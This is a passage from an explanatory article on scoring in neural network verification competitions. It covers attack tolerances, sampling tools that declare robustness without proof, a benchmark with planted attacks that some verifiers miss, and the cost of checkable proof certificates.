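If a tolerance lets the attacker slightly exceed the budget, a model that is robust within the exact budget may have an "attack", and two contradictory verdicts can both count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the attacking input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran that input on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that reported the attack still received full points, but the attack did not count against tools that had declared the model robust.

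### Proofs that others can check

An attack on a CIFAR-100 image consists of 3,072 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes, and a checker can confirm it by running the network once. Competition tools do not have to provide comparable evidence for a verdict of "robust", which the organisers accept unless another tool produces a valid attack.

On the sentence classifiers, the strict scoring counted at least 362 of the 1,080 instances as both robust and open to attack. It credited SobolBox with 795 robust verdicts and α,β-CROWN with attacks on 647 instances, a total of 1,442. SobolBox is a tool that samples inputs, and it sometimes answers "robust" without a proof, as its author acknowledges. With the tolerance of $10^{-6}$, it received 403 penalties.

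Tools that aim to give proofs also make mistakes. Every instance in the SoundnessBench benchmark contains a planted attack that standard gradient methods tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found all 50 attacks, but NeuralSAT wrongly declared 12 instances robust, and CORA 18. The strict scoring also accepted these verdicts.

A proof-producing verifier would output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. For branch and bound, the natural format is the tree of splits, with a set of multipliers for each final case. Adding the linear inequalities, scaled by these multipliers, gives a contradiction. The proof for the maximum network with threshold 1.2 has two cases. In the first, the output equals $x_1$, and $x_1 \leq 1$ contradicts an output above 1.2. The second case is the same with $x_2$.

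Such a proof grows with the number of cases. If each case needs 1,000 multipliers of 4 bytes, a run with a million cases produces a proof of about 4 gigabytes, while an attack takes 12 kilobytes. Storing the multipliers as exact fractions could take more. Some robust networks probably have no short proof, but a trained network may have one if bounds settle most cases early. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs of robustness as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would expose errors in a verifier's reasoning, but a proof about real numbers would still not account for rounding in the deployed program.
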